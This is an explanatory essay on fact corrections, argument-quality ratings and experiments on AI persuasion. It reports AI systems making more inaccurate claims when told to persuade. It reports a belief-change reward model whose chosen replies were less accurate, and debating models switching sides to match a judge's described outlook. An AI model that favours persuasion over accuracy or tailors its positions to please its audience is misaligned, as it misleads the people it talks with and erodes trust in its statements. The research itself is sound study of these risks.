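Most real verdicts depend on what the judge cares about as well as on whether a claim is true. Suppose an AI convinces two regulators that a new drug is 85% likely to be safe, up from 60%. One thinks that approving a dangerous drug is four times as bad as approving a safe one is good, so she needs to be at least 80% sure the drug is safe. The other thinks it is nine times as bad, so he needs to be 90% sure. Both have learned the same amount, but only the first will approve the drug. More evidence about safety could still persuade the second, but someone who objects to the drug on moral grounds may reject it however safe they think it is.

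A fact can also have little to do with the decision. Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In a survey that the political scientist John Sides described on Good Authority, the average guess was 28% of the population, when the real figure was 12%. If people oppose immigration because they think there are so many immigrants, learning the correct number should soften their views.

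Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, ran seven survey experiments over 11 years to test whether correcting people's estimates of the immigrant population changes their attitudes toward immigration. They typically told a random group of people that, according to the Census Bureau, about 12 in every 100 US residents were foreign-born. In one experiment that asked for a guess before and after, people who saw the number lowered their estimates by 6 percentage points, and those whose guesses the researchers explicitly corrected lowered them by 11. Their attitudes toward immigration did not consistently change.

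An earlier draft, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), shows why repeating the experiment mattered, because the 2006 and 2008 results conflicted. Participants said whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot). In 2006, people who guessed and then got the right answer averaged 3.74, against 3.51 for those who only guessed, so the correction seemed to backfire. In 2008, the correction seemed to reduce opposition to immigration, lowering the average from 3.83 to 3.53. When the team combined two larger surveys from 2010, people who received the number scored 0.10 higher than those who guessed, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who had overestimated the most did not respond more to the correction, and telling people about their own ZIP code made no clear difference either.

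Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the mistaken numbers may result from people's attitudes rather than cause them. Someone who dislikes immigration for other reasons may guess high because a high number fits how she feels. Her opinion doesn't depend on the guess, so she isn't being irrational if she keeps that opinion after the guess is corrected. Sides also mentions a study in which a wider set of facts, including how well immigrants do economically and learn the language, did increase support for immigration. That fits the idea that people respond to facts that bear on their reasons.

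People may also be unsure what a number implies. *On the Decision-Relevance of Subjective Beliefs* (Yang, 2023) models people who don't know how to turn a belief about a quantity into a choice, and shows that this uncertainty weakens their response to new information. Someone who learns that immigrants make up 12% of the population, not 28%, still has to decide whether 12% is a lot.

A less flattering explanation is that people look for reasons to keep the opinion they want. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, gave Americans correct information about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare and again found little effect on attitudes. They point to motivated reasoning and shifting goalposts, where a person who loses one argument for her view moves on to another. This is hard to tell apart from honest disagreement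 by looking at attitudes alone, because a person with several good reasons for her view would also keep it after losing one.

Distrust of the speaker can also keep a judge from accepting a fact in the first place. If a speaker would say the same thing whether or not it was true, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a judge should ignore it. But distrust can be partial, as Nyhan, Porter and colleagues found. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* reports two experiments they ran during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In one, people read a news article about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime. Some versions added FBI statistics showing that violent crime had fallen over the long term. On a five-point scale where higher numbers meant a greater perceived rise in crime, Trump supporters in one of the two samples averaged 4.17 without the statistics and 3.31 with them.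 Even when the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman saying that the FBI wasn't to be trusted, they averaged 3.65.

The same supporters' rating of the accuracy of federal crime statistics fell from 3.0 to 2.7 out of 4 after the statistics contradicted Trump. They seem to have believed the numbers despite trusting them somewhat less, so distrust can't be the main reason their opinion of Trump didn't measurably change. A small drop in their opinion is still possible. On a five-point scale, supporters who saw the fact-check rated him 0.10 points lower in one sample and 0.21 lower in the other than supporters who read his claims uncorrected. Both estimates had a margin of error of about a quarter of a point.

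Nyhan and colleagues note that Trump was already notorious for exaggerating, which may have prepared his supporters to stand by him. A supporter who already expected him to exaggerate would learn something about crime from the fact-check but little about Trump. The researchers also tested only one correction at a time, and a long series might have had more effect.

The other experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate. People read Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and half of them then read that unemployment had fallen in both states. Among his supporters, this correction reduced belief in rising unemployment by about half a point on a five-point scale, somewhat more than among Hillary Clinton's supporters. Five days later, the Trump supporters who had seen the correction were less likely to say he had won the debate, but just as likely to say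 they would vote for him.

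## Do ratings of argument quality predict who changes minds?

Researchers who build software that argues have mostly collected ratings of arguments, because a rating takes only one round of questions, while measuring a change of mind usually takes two. Ratings can stand in for belief change only if the arguments people rate highly are also the ones that change their minds.

### What the datasets ask

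Argument mining uses software to find arguments in ordinary text and identify which side they support, as Project Debater did with newspaper articles. Software that finds hundreds of arguments for a motion also has to pick the best ones, and in the second half of the 2010s researchers built large collections of human judgments to train and test it.

In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) had people compare about 16,000 pairs of arguments on 32 topics. Both arguments in a pair defended the same side, so raters couldn't just choose the side they agreed with. To clean up unreliable answers, the researchers checked whether the choices formed a consistent ranking, in which if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In *What makes a convincing argument?*, they labeled 26,000 written explanations of why one argument was more convincing than another.

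Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) broke "convincing" into parts in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. They surveyed theories of what makes an argument good and sorted them under three headings. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are believable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Rhetorical quality is effectiveness in persuading readers, and covers clarity, credibility, emotional appeal, suitable language and the order of the points. Dialectical quality is about the wider dispute, including whether the argument deals with objections. For example, a well-written case for a bus lane is rhetorically strong but dialectically weak if it doesn't address the objection that the lane would push cars onto other streets.

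The scheme has 15 ratings, including subdivisions and an overall score, and three experts used it to rate about 300 texts. The "effectiveness" rating is an expert's guess about how readers would react, not a measure of belief change. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth et al. (2020) trained software to predict the 15 ratings from an argument's text alone, and rhetorical quality seemed the hardest to predict.

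IBM's researchers asked the more practical question of how well an argument would work, word for word, in a persuasive speech. In Toledo and colleagues' *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), people rated 5,300 arguments this way. The researchers expected this criterion to favor concise phrasing and penalize typos. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics. Ten people read each argument and said whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech on the same side, regardless of their own opinion.

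The scores, which run from 0 to 1, partly reflect good English. An argument that payday loans "trap people in debt" scored 1. An argument for subsidizing student loans "for reach excelent education" scored 0.05, although access to education is a good reason to subsidize them.

Raters also disagreed a lot about quality. Their average agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed at 0.83 about which side an argument supported, so they were evidently reading the arguments but had different ideas of what makes one good. Averaging ten answers helps, but when Gretz and colleagues split the ten raters into two groups of five, the groups' average scores correlated at only 0.42. By the standard formula for pooling raters, the scores of two panels of ten would correlate at about 0.59.

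None of these collections records whether a reader changed her mind. Researchers have therefore used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) compared similar replies to the same post, some of which had earned a delta. *Change My View?* (2026) points out, however, that a delta is a yes-or-no mark from one person and almost certainly misses smaller shifts. People who post there are also unusual in having asked for disagreement.

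### Does the highest-rated message persuade the most?

Health campaigners have long chosen messages by asking people which ones seem most persuasive. In 2018 the communication researcher O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages with data on both ratings and actual effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of the pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Some of the misses were probably unavoidable, because if two anti-smoking ads work almost equally well, no rating can reliably identify the better one.

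Dillard, Weber and Vail's 2007 meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, looks more encouraging. It combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude afterward. O'Keefe responds that such correlations compare people, while a campaigner needs to compare messages. The invented scores below, from three viewers of each ad, show how much the two comparisons can differ.

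| | Viewers' ratings (out of 10) | Their belief change (points) | Average rating | Average belief change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 6, 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Ad B | 5, 6, 7 | 4, 8, 12 | 6 | 8 |

Across the six viewers, ratings and belief change correlate at 0.66, yet the ad with the higher average rating is the less persuasive one. This can happen when some viewers rate any ad highly and also change their beliefs more in response to it. High ratings then help identify persuadable people but not persuasive ads. A developer who trains an AI on ratings is also choosing between messages, so the 0.41 gives little reassurance.

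Ratings may also mix several judgments. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a survey of 155 students and 100 community members, found that people combine an overall impression of a message's impact with opinions about its features. A feature they like, such as lively writing, could raise the rating even if it changes nobody's mind.

*I understand your perspective* (2026) notes that much of the work on persuasive language models is still about how people perceive them, yet the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes the link between perceived and actual effectiveness as relatively weak. The two measures sometimes agree. In one experiment that the 2024 review describes, people rated COVID-19 vaccine messages by GPT-3 as more persuasive than official ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and were also more favorable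 to getting the vaccine afterward.

### Llama against 20 experienced debaters

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) collected quality ratings, verdicts and belief change from the same people, which helps show how the three relate. It studied 100 Oxford-style debates, each six turns long, between 20 experienced human debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta released in 2024. Five raters saw an anonymized version of each debate, chose a winner, and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality. They also gave their own position on the motion before and after seeing the debate.

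Llama won 51.2% of the time, which would be 256 of 500 verdicts if each rater's verdict counted once. An even match could easily produce that result. Llama ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but only equaled them on most measures of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality.

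Llama's better presentation therefore gave it no obvious advantage in verdicts. Presentation could have helped Llama a little while some weakness not visible in the averages hurt it about as much. Only an experiment that varied the style of the same arguments could rule that out. But if clarity and confidence decided debates, Llama should have won more than half of them.

Raters' own positions tended to shift toward whichever side they had named the winner, whether that side was Llama or a human. A rater may adopt a position because it won the debate, name it the winner because she has come to agree with it, or adjust her second answer about her own position to match her verdict. In any case, the verdict went along with belief change, unlike the knowledge rating in Project Debater's preschool debate, where one side got the higher rating but opinion moved toward the other. Llama 3.1 is now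 old, so the even result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

### Arguing against one's own view

In Belluzzo's debates, the quality scores and verdicts differed but didn't conflict. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models argue better for positions they hold, and its quality scores conflicted with its verdicts.

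The researchers began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each question five times and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any where a model changed its answer, leaving 145. The models debated each other over three rounds, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

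All four models did better when they defended what they believed, both in debate and in consultancy, where a model argues without an opponent. The researchers then gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that one debater had produced on the same question, one for its own belief and one against. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which was which, and it consistently rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence, more examples and more attacks on the opponent.

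Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort, which may produce more elaborate arguments that seem better. They add that it is unclear whether this explanation, which comes from research on people, applies to AI.

A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. Haiku tended to choose the same side of a question no matter who argued it, with about 85% consistency in debates and 78% in consultancy. Models that learned from similar text may well hold similar views. If so, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending Haiku's too. A debater on the other side would need more evidence and more attacks, and could argue better and still lose. Having each model argue both sides, as one format did, doesn't remove this problem, because Haiku would still tend to favor the same side.

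Before some sessions, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, then let the model choose which side to argue. The models often switched to the side that matched the judge's outlook, but rarely argued against their own belief when they had no description. The real judge had instructions to be objective, so switching probably lost the models the advantage of arguing for what they believed.

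Because both judges were models, the experiment can't show that people would be more persuaded by an AI that argues for what it believes. "More persuasive" here means that Haiku chose that side more often; nobody measured beliefs before and after. The mismatch between persuasion and quality may also come from using different judges, since Haiku ruled on whole sessions and GPT-5-chat compared single arguments. Haiku also had a marked preference for the second speaker, who won significantly more often in five of the six pairings of models when able to read the other debater's latest argument before replying. People may also favor whoever speaks last, but this experiment can't show by how much.

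### Can a language model do the rating?

Researchers increasingly use models to rate arguments because models are cheaper than people. One way to check a model's ratings is to compare its scores for the arguments with its choice of winner. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, ran this check on 51 debates, most of them between a person and one of OpenAI's chat models. Five professional annotators and four language models scored the strength of each argument and named a winner.

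For the human annotators, the debater with the higher total score was also the winner in 73% of cases. The models averaged 55%, ranging from 71% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 to 35% for DeepSeek R1. The annotators called about a quarter of the debates a draw. The models almost never did, so a model that picked winners at random would have matched its own scores about half the time.

A mismatch can be reasonable, because one decisive reply can outweigh several good points, and a debater can raise a total by making many arguments. But the models also picked the second debater, who was usually the AI, 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the humans. That looks more like a bias than a subtle view of the debate.

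The annotators agreed closely about the quality of the arguments, at 0.86 on a scale like the one Gretz and colleagues used, but only at 0.41 about who had won. They were professionals with detailed instructions, which may be why they agreed about quality much more than IBM's crowd workers did. Even so, two annotators who scored the arguments almost identically could easily name different winners.

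De Wynter and Yuan also asked the people who had debated the AI what they thought of it. Those who faced a version with built-in rules for debating rated its persuasive skill at 3.8 out of 5, but only 11% (about three of 28) said they had changed their position. They had chosen their own topics, preferably ones they had strong opinions about, so few were likely to change their minds however good the AI was.

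The researchers then turned the transcripts into audio, with similar voices for both sides, and played them to three groups of five listeners. Listeners in the group that didn't know an AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% in the two groups that did know. Fifteen listeners are too few for a precise estimate, but all of them heard the same words, so no score for the text could have predicted the difference.

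Models do better when they only have to rank speeches. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models 631 of the speeches that people had rated in Project Debater's evaluation. The larger models mostly ranked the speeches similarly to the human raters, although some advanced ones, such as o3, did worse than expected. The larger models also gave lower scores than people did, especially to machine-made speeches. One version of Alibaba's Qwen gave speeches by human experts about 4 out of 5, as people did, but gave those by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

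The best of these model judges rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. Since these judges agree fairly well with people about which speeches are good, many people might also prefer GPT-4.1's speeches. The result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 would change more minds, because the human ratings that the models learned to match didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. *DebateBench* (2025) has the same limit. It tests whether models can predict the scores that official adjudicators gave to 256 tournament speeches, and a model could predict every score without being able to predict what an ordinary audience would believe afterward.

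Model ratings can still help screen out weak debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used a model to score each side from 1 to 5 on written clarity, organization, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct, and a debate passed only if both sides got at least 27 points out of 30. A debater could get 15 of those points for clarity, organization and conduct, and would then need an average of 4 on the other three criteria. This kind of screen keeps incoherent debates out of an experiment, but it doesn't identify which side will persuade anyone.

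### Which qualities go with changed minds?

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, compared TreeDebater, a system that plans its replies in advance, with an older system called Agent4Debate. They collected persuasiveness ratings for each debate, along with votes taken before and after it. Three people judged each debate, and each system argued both sides of every motion. The ratings below are simple averages over the opening, rebuttal and closing speeches.

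| Underlying model | System | Average rating (out of 5) | Votes that shifted its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | TreeDebater | 3.57 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Agent4Debate | 2.95 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | TreeDebater | 3.65 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Agent4Debate | 3.70 | 30% |

With Gemini, the system with much higher ratings also won many more votes, but with DeepSeek, the system with the slightly lower average rating won more. The samples are tiny (about 24 pairs of votes for Gemini and 42 for DeepSeek), so the second result could be chance. But the pattern is plausible, since a rating that can separate a poor speech from a good one may be useless for choosing between two good ones.

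The motion also mattered. In four of the seven DeepSeek motions, the same side won whichever system defended it. Wang and colleagues concluded that once both debaters are reasonably good, audiences rely more on their own beliefs about the motion than on the debating. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports experiments in which people who began near the middle of an 11-point scale changed their position somewhat more than those who began near either end, and personality affected which arguments moved them. A single quality score for an argument has to average over these differences between motions and listeners.

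Responsiveness, which belongs to the dialectical part of Wachsmuth's scheme, is the quality best linked to belief change. Zhang and colleagues analyzed 108 Intelligence Squared debates, in which the side that gains more votes wins. During the open discussion, the eventual winners took up more of their opponents' points, usually to challenge them. A program that tracked how the two sides used each other's points picked the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of words each side spoke did not predict the winner. Counting shared words is a crude way to detect engagement, and skilled debaters may both engage more and persuade more for other reasons. But the finding fits the preschool debate, in which Project Debater never properly answered Natarajan's argument about better uses for the money.

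*Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports Tan's finding that successful replies on ChangeMyView tended to use different content words from the original post, which suggests that they brought in something new. They were also longer and used more italics and bullet points. Style may therefore play some part, although people who format their replies may also think harder about what they say. Length may matter more on a forum than in a live debate, where both sides get roughly equal time.

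Clarity, confidence and formality mostly reflect style once the writing is good enough to follow. Llama scored highest on these but won only about half its debates. Convincingness scores are more useful when one argument is much better than the other, as with the two Gemini systems, but they are a poor guide when the arguments are similarly strong. Evidence scores are harder to interpret. In Belluzzo's debates the two sides were about equal on evidence, and in Carro's experiment the arguments with more evidence were for the positions that lost more often, probably because those positions were harder to defend.

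## Do people now change their minds when an AI gives them more information?

Carro's experiment couldn't separate the effect of evidence from the judge's own leanings. To do that, researchers have to decide at random when an AI should rely on evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that did this, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Language models tried to move people toward an assigned side on one of 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

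### Eight ways to argue

For each conversation, the researchers picked one of eight instructions at random. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out the person's views before arguing. The instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points toward the AI's side, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the person's views first both did worse than the basic instruction.

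Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a speaker makes in a conversation, was highest under the information prompt. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all combinations of model, training and instruction, claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion. But the researchers did not randomize the number of claims, only the instructions, so fact-heavy conversations may also have persuaded people because they sounded more expert.

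A second language model checked the claims by searching the web, and its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. That share fell when the most persuasive models followed the most persuasive instruction.

| Model | Accurate claims under other instructions | Accurate claims under the information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
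| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The models also made many more claims under the information prompt, which these percentages don't show. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that prompt and fewer than 10 otherwise. That works out to at least 15 accurate and 9 inaccurate claims, compared with at most 8 accurate and about 2 inaccurate ones. People who talked to the model under the information prompt therefore received about twice as many accurate claims and about four times as many inaccurate ones.

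The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. Across the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. The errors may be a by-product of volume, since a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes will probably include some less reliable claims. The Llama test was weak, however, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

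### A reward model for belief change

The same researchers also trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict how far a person's belief would move, given the conversation up to any point. They trained it on 56,283 conversations whose outcomes they knew. It is a reward model like the one used in RLHF, except that it predicts belief change rather than raters' preferences.

At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible messages, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The chatbot was not trained on these predictions.

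With open Llama models, this selection added 2.3 points of persuasion and about one claim per conversation, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Selection raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg's team suggests that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

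Claim density explains little of the Llama models' 2.3-point gain, since one extra claim would add only about 0.3 points on average. Either the reward model mostly selected for something else, such as claims that better fitted the person's last message, or the claims it selected were worth far more than average.

The loss of accuracy was small, but it occurred without anyone asking for false claims. The reward model predicted only belief change, so a false claim lowered a reply's score only if it made the reply less convincing. Picking the best of a dozen replies is also a milder form of optimization than training a chatbot directly on such a score.

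Training a model on persuasive material doesn't always make it less accurate. The team also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The share of the models' claims that were accurate rose by 4.9 percentage points, but the models became no more persuasive.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts in a second set of experiments, with the latest results dating from November 2026. They analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants discussed one of ten policy positions or, in the last experiment, a charity, and weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who chose their issues, researched them in advance, practiced, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the policy conversations, every AI had the information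 prompt that had worked best in 2025.

The AI moved people 6 points further than the debaters did. It also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points, although the canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. The debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments, but they still moved people 4.1 points less than the AI did.

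Part of the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its messages. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it lost 4.2 points and only tied with the coached debaters.

The limit also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven points, and the AI seemed more human to them. Unlike in many of the earlier comparisons, perceived informativeness, argument quality and belief change all fell. Because the limit changed length, speed and claim density at once, this result doesn't establish which of them mattered.

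To look at claims separately, the team compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasion between groups, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. That difference alone would be weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, because there were only 13 groups and the two counts rise together. But in individual conversations, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

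Inaccurate claims were also as strongly tied as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. People rarely noticed when claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the suspicion that the partner had "lied or made things up". A high informativeness rating in these conversations is therefore better evidence that the persuader made many claims than that the claims were true.

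### Why this isn't a rematch of 2019

In 2019, Project Debater seemed more informative than its opponent, but the audience moved toward the opponent. That pattern reversed in the 2026 experiments, where people said the AI had taught them more than the professional canvassers had and also moved further toward the AI's position.

The two results still can't be compared directly. The biggest difference is that Natarajan and the machine spoke to the same people, so he could answer its arguments. In 2026, only the participant argued the other side. A lead of 6 points means the AI moved its listeners further than the debaters moved theirs, but it doesn't show who would have won if the same people had heard both.

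The 2019 format also limited how much either side could say, whereas the unrestricted AI wrote more than five times as many words per message as the debaters. Project Debater gave a speech to a hall, while the newer models typed to one person at a time and could respond to that person's objections. The 2026 team measured opinions with a slider, while IBM counted the votes of an audience that mostly agreed with the machine already.

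Belluzzo's debates, in which the older Llama 3.1 broke even, came closer to the 2019 format. For a real rematch, researchers would have to give a current model and a champion debater equal time before the same audience and ask them both of IBM's questions.

### Can fewer facts work as well?

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether an AI that says less always persuades less, as it would if only volume mattered. Their participants were Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, then discussed it with an AI that argued against it. In the first of two experiments, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

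| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be as brief as possible while still persuasive | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change, an instruction not to use evidence or reasoned argument, clearly weakened the effect. The AI still said that the theory was false, but used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. Because the instruction ruled out both evidence and reasoning, the result doesn't show what effect facts would have without reasoning.

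The brief version used about half as many words and made a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2). At the 0.3 points per claim found in the 2025 political conversations, making 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced the persuasive effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the estimated effect was 2.7 points larger, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. A small reduction is still possible, but 2.6 points falls just outside that interval.

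The topics may explain the difference. If a person doubts the Moon landings because the flag seems to wave, an AI can answer with the single fact that the flag hung from a horizontal rod. Policy questions usually have no such decisive fact. One voter cares about a policy's cost and another about its fairness, so an AI that makes more points has a better chance of addressing both concerns. The brief AI also made more claims than the restricted AI in the debater experiment, and cutting claims may make an AI less persuasive only below a certain number.

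In the second experiment, with the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, by 11.8 after a single message written for that person, and by 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Most of the effect therefore didn't require several turns of conversation. Among those who began on the "true" side of the scale and had the conversation, 23% ended on the "false" side. If asked only for a true-or-false answer, about three-quarters of these people would have given the same one as before.

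Tone can matter as much as detail. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 Americans short AI answers about factual claims and matters of opinion. The less detailed answers had one source and one key fact, and the more detailed ones had at least two of each, plus statistics. The researchers also presented the same content in three tones: hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", plain, or confident with words like "undoubtedly".

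Detailed answers moved beliefs about 3.7 points further toward the AI's position. A plain tone moved them 5.8 points further than a hedged one, while an emphatic tone moved them only 3.4 points further. Detail and a plain tone also made people more likely to change sides, but an emphatic tone didn't do so reliably. An AI could therefore persuade people more by dropping its hedges than by adding evidence, even where the hedges were justified. The AI was always right on the factual questions, so the experiment can't show whether detail makes a wrong answer equally convincing.

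People barely noticed the effect of the detail. They rated the AI's influence on their decision at 62 out of 100 for detailed answers and 59 for brief ones.

### Informed, overwhelmed or too rushed to object?

A long list of facts could change someone's mind for good reasons or bad ones. Hackenburg's team gives three possible explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point a person cares about, or people may assume that a case with many arguments is strong.

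The first two are compatible with careful judgment, as long as the claims are true. The third is a mistake when the list comes from an AI that could produce an equally long one for the opposite side, because the list's length is then almost no evidence for either side.

The amount of information may also leave people no chance to argue back. When a debater sends 54 words and then spends 95 seconds on the next message, the other person has time to think of an objection. An AI that replies at once with 294 words may raise six new points before the person has dealt with the first. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that people might end up "drowning in information", unable to tell which points matter most.

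Another reason people argue less with an AI is that many see its position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it, according to *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026). Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

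That can't easily explain the AI's lead over debaters, because nobody told those participants what they were talking to, though some may have guessed. It may also depend on the topic. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which conspiracy believers changed their minds about as much when they thought their partner was a human expert. People with a firm belief may argue back with any partner, but few people will try hard to defend evening exercise.

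The AI's effect didn't fade faster than the debaters' effect. It probably would have if the AI had won by rushing people, since psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. The success of the brief conversations about conspiracy theories is also evidence that an AI doesn't have to overwhelm people to persuade them. In Wu's experiment, people misread which side the AI was on about as often with brief answers as with detailed ones, although even the detailed answers were short.

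The evidence on policy questions is less clear. People may have learned useful facts, given up trying to check them, or both, and we can't tell which from their own ratings of how much they learned. A quiz afterward would help, especially if it included some of the AI's false claims. Researchers could also send the same 37 claims more slowly, to separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of having too little time to respond.

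### How long it lasts and whether people act on it

In one of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again after five to ten months. Among these participants, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

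The AI still had a lead of 1.5 points, so people weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear at the time. But about six-sevenths of its effect had disappeared. Changes in belief about conspiracy theories seem to last longer, since Costello and colleagues report that an earlier experiment found no substantial fading after two months. Someone who learns why the flag on the Moon had a rod may have no further reason to doubt the landing, while a voter will keep hearing new arguments about taxes.

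Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, which found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior could be unrelated, and that conversations with a lot of information did worse at getting people to take political action. An AI trained to change opinions might therefore learn the wrong approach for changing behavior.

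For their own test of behavior, the researchers gave the AI a different instruction, which was to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. Afterward, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. The AI was still supplying facts, but about what the listener's own action would do. The experiment didn't include an AI with the general information prompt, so it can't show how much the choice of facts mattered.

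Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what they gave.

### Why hasn't this shown up in elections?

If AI is better than professionals at changing minds, its effects should be visible outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that none are visible in politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 US midterm elections, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Yet Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. He also points to foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on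 them covered five, none of which gained a real audience.

The election result is weak evidence. An ad made with AI is still a one-way message, while the experiments mostly tested conversations. Many things affect an election, and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads.

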